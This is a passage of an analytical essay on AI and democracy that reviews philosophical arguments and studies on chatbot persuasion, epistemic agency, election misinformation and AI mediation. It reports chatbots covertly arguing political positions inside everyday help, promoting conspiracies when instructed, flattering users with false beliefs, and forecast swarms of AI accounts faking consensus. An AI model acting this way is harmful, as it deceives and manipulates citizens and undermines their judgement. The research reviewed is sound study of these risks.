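His last step is more doubtful. He writes that once citizens' epistemic agency has eroded in this way, "there is no longer a ground for democracy". But many people support democracy because citizens are equals and laws apply to all of them, which remains true when they are confused. Defenders of democracy have good reason to keep that argument, since would-be technocrats also claim that confused citizens should not rule. Hannon, in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology*, rejects the objection that claims about knowledge are too precarious to support the case for democracy, but even if such claims can be defended, that does not make them the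 only ground.

### Five problems with language models

In *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy*, Coeckelbergh describes five problems with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He is mainly concerned with thick democracy, but each problem can also cause trouble in democracies where citizens only vote.

| Problem | Thin democracy | Thick democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | People vote on the basis of false information | Citizens deliberate from false premises |
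| Uncertainty | Voters cannot tell how the government has performed | Nobody can settle factual disputes |
| Separate group truths | People can vote, but with little knowledge of other views | Citizens stop listening, and debate may turn into insults or threats |
| Indifference to truth | The most persuasive demagogue wins | Evidence stops counting in debate |
| Output trapped in the past | Voters judge parties by old positions | Debate misses new concerns |

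Falsehood can come from a model's mistakes or from people who use it to deceive. Coeckelbergh thinks language models make the problem of falsehood worse because they produce convincing text whether or not it is true. People become uncertain when there is so much false material that they can no longer find the truth. He quotes Hannah Arendt, who wrote that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule is someone who no longer distinguishes fact from fiction. People whose groups hold separate truths are instead too certain to listen to anyone else.

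The charge of indifference to truth comes from Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), who call ChatGPT's output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Coeckelbergh fears that people surrounded by such text may also stop caring about truth. He is not entirely consistent here, because he also says that developers generally intend their models to produce true output. And people can still care about truth when they use a chatbot, as when someone asks it where to vote and wants the right address.

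A more likely danger is that even conscientious users who care about the truth may mistake fluent writing for careful checking. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence.

### Whether live search frees AI from the past

Coeckelbergh takes the fifth problem, "epistemic anachronism", from Wihbey's *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (2024). Models learn from records of the past, while democracy depends partly on things that citizens have not yet expressed, such as unpopular opinions that some people hide until they hear others voice them, or knowledge from experience that people have never put into words. If people learn what matters from AI, and AI then learns from what those people write, old ideas and priorities may keep returning. Coeckelbergh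 calls this loop "epistemic incest".

Many chatbots can now search the web before answering, which helps with recent facts, such as who won an election held after the model was trained. But the model also has to use what it finds. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested this by giving three models passages about parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In one condition, they replaced a party's real position with that of an ideologically distant party. The models still generally followed the passage. In the German test, their average score for faithful, impartial and suitably cautious answers stayed within one percentage point of the usual 97%.

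The models did worse when the passages did not settle the question. When the researchers removed the relevant passage, GPT-5.4 declined to give a position, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash often noted the gap and then answered from stored knowledge. In the German test, 93% of these answers from Claude and 79% of those from Qwen matched the party's actual position, probably because the models' training data ran almost up to the election. Such answers would become less accurate as parties changed their policies. Contradictory passages were even harder, lowering the average score to 80%. Peters and colleagues supplied the passages, so the experiment does not show how well models find current information on the web.

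Live search doesn't remove the loop either. Wihbey imagines an AI news outlet in a region that has lost its newspapers. It searches the web for council meetings and police reports, and emails residents for comments. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk*, he describes what could follow: the outlet covers a school board, residents turn up angry at the next meeting, and the outlet reports their anger. The information is current, but the AI's own coverage has helped shape what people are angry about.

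Wihbey acknowledges that human editors have always had this kind of influence, but he calls the comparison "beside the point". The comparison matters if the question is whether AI makes things worse, and in his example the alternative is no local news at all. The loop will also be weaker if residents keep publishing things the AI did not prompt, such as complaints about a road it has never covered. Live search addresses much of the objection that AI relies on outdated facts. It does less to reduce AI's influence on which facts people discuss, and it cannot find what nobody has written down.

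### How much control citizens have and need

Defenders of thin democracy can accept much of this argument and still deny that democracy is in danger. Coeckelbergh replies that a vote must express the voter's own choice. This is a good answer to people who value elections because they express voters' choices, but it has less force against those who value elections mainly as a way to remove governments without bloodshed, since elections can do that even if many voters are easily led.

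It is also unclear how much control people have over their beliefs even without AI. A person cannot decide to believe that Paris is in Italy, even for a large reward. In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Roeber disputes the view that people cannot believe at will, but calls it "virtually epistemological orthodoxy". If that view is right, people never had the power to choose their beliefs, so AI cannot take it away.

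Coeckelbergh answers in the 2025 article that his account is only "medium voluntarist", meaning that what people believe depends partly on their will and partly on their surroundings. A clearer answer would be that control over beliefs means responding to reasons. Kearl develops such a model in *Epistemic control without voluntarism*. Claire cannot drop her belief on command, but she has some control if good evidence would change her mind. AI reduces that control if it keeps the evidence from her or makes her less responsive to it.

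On this account, trusting AI can be an exercise of agency. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that moving from a list of search results to a single fluent answer can transfer epistemic agency to the machine, because users no longer compare the sources. This is true of someone who accepts every answer, but someone who has checked a chatbot's record on similar questions is more like a patient who trusts a doctor for good reasons. Coeckelbergh criticizes people who "blindly trust" a model's output, and in his 2025 article he explicitly leaves reliance on experts for another occasion. He therefore does not explain when relying on AI would be reasonable.

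AI could also increase Claire's control. She could ask a chatbot for the best evidence against her belief, which her friends would never give her. Coeckelbergh acknowledges in the 2022 paper that AI might have good effects on democracy but does not discuss them. His argument therefore shows at most that AI can weaken citizens' control over their beliefs, not that it does so on balance.

### Starting from the citizen or from society

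Coeckelbergh's remedies include teaching people statistics and how to reflect on their beliefs, using social media algorithms that disrupt bubbles, and regulating technology companies. Seger starts from a society's capacity to act and therefore focuses more on monitoring threats and preparing for crises. The approaches overlap because citizens cannot exercise much agency without good sources.

The two approaches can still lead to different judgements of the same situation. Suppose all citizens believed whatever one accurate public broadcaster told them. Their society could respond quickly to a flood, which would count in its favour on Seger's approach, although it would be badly exposed if the broadcaster failed. Coeckelbergh would object even if the broadcaster never failed, because the citizens would have stopped forming their own beliefs. Now suppose that citizens weighed all the evidence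 carefully, but flood warnings took three days to reach them. They would keep their epistemic agency, but the warnings would come too late to protect their homes.

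## What studies show about AI, public opinion and trust

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper, Seger and colleagues, 2026) describes three main ways AI could damage public knowledge. It can persuade and manipulate people, sometimes by accident, as when a chatbot flatters a user who holds a false belief. It can encourage cognitive offloading, in which people leave their thinking to a machine. It can also create feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and the range of ideas narrows. The researchers expect these mechanisms to amplify one another. They also think AI could do a great deal to improve public knowledge, though not by default.

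The evidence is strongest for persuasion, because researchers can test it with one conversation and two surveys. The effects of offloading and feedback loops may take years to appear.

### How well AI persuades people who talk to it

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

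The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also helped choose the topics and were free to research them in advance at the researchers' expense. AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
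| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. The AI averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words at human speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

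The total number of these claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false. If control over one's beliefs means responding to reasons, these participants had some control, but they could not tell which reasons were sound.

AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour too. However, the conversations that change attitudes most do not always change behaviour most, so a shift in opinion is a poor predictor of how many people will act.

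When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

Other experiments compare AI with political advertising. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In an earlier experiment, described in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

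AI may be better at making people doubt their political views than at making them more certain. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told an AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations with the AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots will harden everyone's existing opinions, at least in the short term.

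### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot could also slip political arguments into everyday help. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

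Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a chatbot with a hidden position on one policy would change few minds in two months of ordinary use. It does not show that hiding an argument's purpose weakens it, because everyone in the open conversation discussed the policy, whereas people in the covert group had to bring it up themselves. If only one in ten did, an average effect of 0.034 across the group would mean an effect of about 0.34 on those who did, almost as large as that of the open conversation.

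The chatbot also pushed each person away from their starting view, so it pushed opposite sides in opposite directions. A company or government that wanted to change policy would push everyone the same way, perhaps on many subjects at once. A shift of one percentage point could then decide a close referendum.

### Organised campaigns and the 2026 midterms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) forecast a form of covert influence carried out by swarms of AI-controlled accounts. The accounts in a swarm keep stable identities, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Thousands of them could make a fringe view look popular in many communities at once. Readers might then mistake one operator's message for the agreement of many independent people, as with the voters in the Condorcet example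 who all copied one adviser.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional and cite a precedent that gives reason to doubt them. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a campaign on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes limits of cost and speed that held back human operators. But people's attention is still limited, however many accounts compete for it.

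The known campaigns are more modest than the forecast. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an October 2026 report from OpenAI that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some outlets published them. This shows that AI can help a small team get past editors, but the number of stories is weak evidence of how many people read or believed them.

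American campaigns used AI openly and on a much larger scale. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, and Republicans then lost heavily.

Election results alone cannot support the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won in Texas, but the fakes could still have lost him votes. To measure the advertisements' effect, a campaign would have to show them in some randomly chosen areas and withhold them in others.

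Sceptics have a stronger argument than the election results. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to these systems, yet there is no evidence of their persuasive power in real-world use. This should lower estimates of the danger only somewhat, because a one-point effect would be hard to separate from everything else that happens in an election. Campaigns were also still experimenting in 2026, for example with the AI text messages described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

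*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting voters to engage with them, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. With the models of early 2025, AI would therefore have cut a campaign's cost per persuaded voter by about a quarter to a half. This is a useful advantage, but a much smaller one than the laboratory results suggest.

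### Distrust and better judgement

The liar's dividend has some experimental support. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) report five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals. Falsely calling a written report misinformation won politicians more support than apologising or staying silent. The tactic mostly failed against video, but the experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so politicians may now find it easier to dismiss a recording.

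Growing doubt can mean that people have become more suspicious of all reports or better at spotting fakes. Suppose a reader believes 80% of genuine reports and 40% of fakes. If a warning reduces these figures to 60% and 20%, the reader has become more suspicious but is not much better at telling the two apart, and now rejects twice as many genuine reports. If the warning leaves belief in genuine reports at 80% and cuts belief in fakes to 20%, the reader's judgement has improved. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a survey that asks only how much people trust the news.

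*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers came to trust the news less, including the newspaper itself. Yet they visited its website and app 2.5% more often in the following days, and slightly more of them were still subscribers five months later. One explanation is that a relatively reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common. But these readers already had such a source, and people without one might respond to the same warning by giving up on news.

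Labelling messages as AI-generated seems to do little to improve trust or judgement. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Responding the same way to both labels need not be a mistake, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

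*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short lesson in AI literacy can make people harder for AI to persuade. This is an improvement only if people resist misleading arguments more than sound ones.

Asking a chatbot is not yet a good way to check whether an image is real. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

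### Accuracy, sameness and public consultations

Many people now see AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of Americans who get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. This second figure depends on what people notice, so it would miss mistakes they believed and might include correct answers they wrongly doubted.

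Researchers can measure accuracy more directly on questions with official answers. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an audit in which Kevin Greene of Princeton University asked AI systems when, where and how to vote and who was eligible. Accuracy was mostly about 92% to 95%, though some models refused to respond. It was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Even an error rate of 5% to 8% matters here because a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting, and the risk is greater for Spanish speakers.

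Even accurate AI could make people's judgements more alike. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in data analysis to study a policy with the help of an AI agent and recommend whether to continue it. For four choices of method, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

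If a thousand specialists used an agent with the same preference, about 860 might choose the same method and believe they had decided for themselves. Both options were defensible, so nobody in the experiment was wrong, but a flaw in the favoured method would affect most of the analyses at once. The experiment was small and involved technical work, so it does not show how far citizens would follow a chatbot on questions they already have opinions about.

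It is less clear whether people who leave their thinking to AI become worse at it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a study by Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools did worse on critical thinking. This may be because people who dislike demanding mental work use AI more, and the review concludes that conversational AI has not been shown to make people rely on it for their thinking in the long term. When people use AI may also matter. TIME (2026) describes an experiment in which people with enough time performed worse if they used AI early, partly because they stuck to its first framing of the problem. People who thought the issue through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views.

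Governments could also lose a source of knowledge about the public. When an agency invites comments on a proposed rule, its staff may take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares and knows about the subject. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI makes this sign unreliable, even if every comment comes from a real, verified person. Anyone can now send an expert-sounding letter after a minute's effort, and a million such letters could overwhelm the agency. This is an argument about what could happen. The same tool can also help a tenant who writes poorly but knows exactly what is wrong with a housing rule to explain the problem.

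### Correcting false beliefs and finding common ground

An AI that quickly supplies many relevant facts can also help people give up false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. They told the AI to argue either for or against the theory. It changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more.

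Truth still had some advantages. Arguments against the conspiracies produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for them, and later corrections could undo the harm done by the arguments for them. The debunking conversations greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the misleading ones had little effect. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. Whether such conversations help or harm public knowledge therefore depends heavily on the people who build and instruct the models.

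AI may also help people listen to opponents. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument if they thought an AI had written it. They were also more willing to share it and felt less hostile towards the other side.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator with small groups in Britain. It read members' opinions on divisive questions, drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The researchers named the system after Habermas, though his idea of deliberation may call for more direct discussion between participants.

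### From an experiment to a country

To estimate an effect on a whole country, one also needs to know how many people AI reaches, how long the effect lasts and what rival messages they hear. In a survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October, whose dates and size appear in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. Suppose each of these people had one conversation as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments:

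| Who has a persuasive conversation | Average shift across all adults |
|---|---|
| Everyone, all pushed the same way | 12.9 points |
| 8% of adults, all pushed the same way | 1.0 point |
| The same 8%, five to ten months later | 0.15 points |
| The same 8%, half pushed each way with equal force | 0 points |

These are points on a scale of agreement, so they do not translate directly into votes. The 8% figure may also be too high for this purpose, because most people in the survey who used chatbots for the elections wanted information about candidates or issues. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports this finding. In the chatbot records that Bode and Groome discuss, people asked for political facts far more often than for advice on how to vote. On the other hand, people also encounter AI in search results and campaign texts,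 they may have many conversations rather than one, and the effect of a conversation just before an election has little time to fade.

A chatbot's influence also depends on who chooses to talk to it. Participants in these experiments had volunteered for paid studies, but many people would ignore a campaign's chatbot or close the window after one message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign had contacted them. People reacted worse when the campaign used AI, and worse when it tried to persuade them. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

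Rival messages offer less protection if they all pass through the same system. The effects of two parties' equally good chatbots might cancel out, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying both could decide which positions its models will argue for. Neither party could fully answer the other on a subject the company had ruled out, even if both had paid for the same access.
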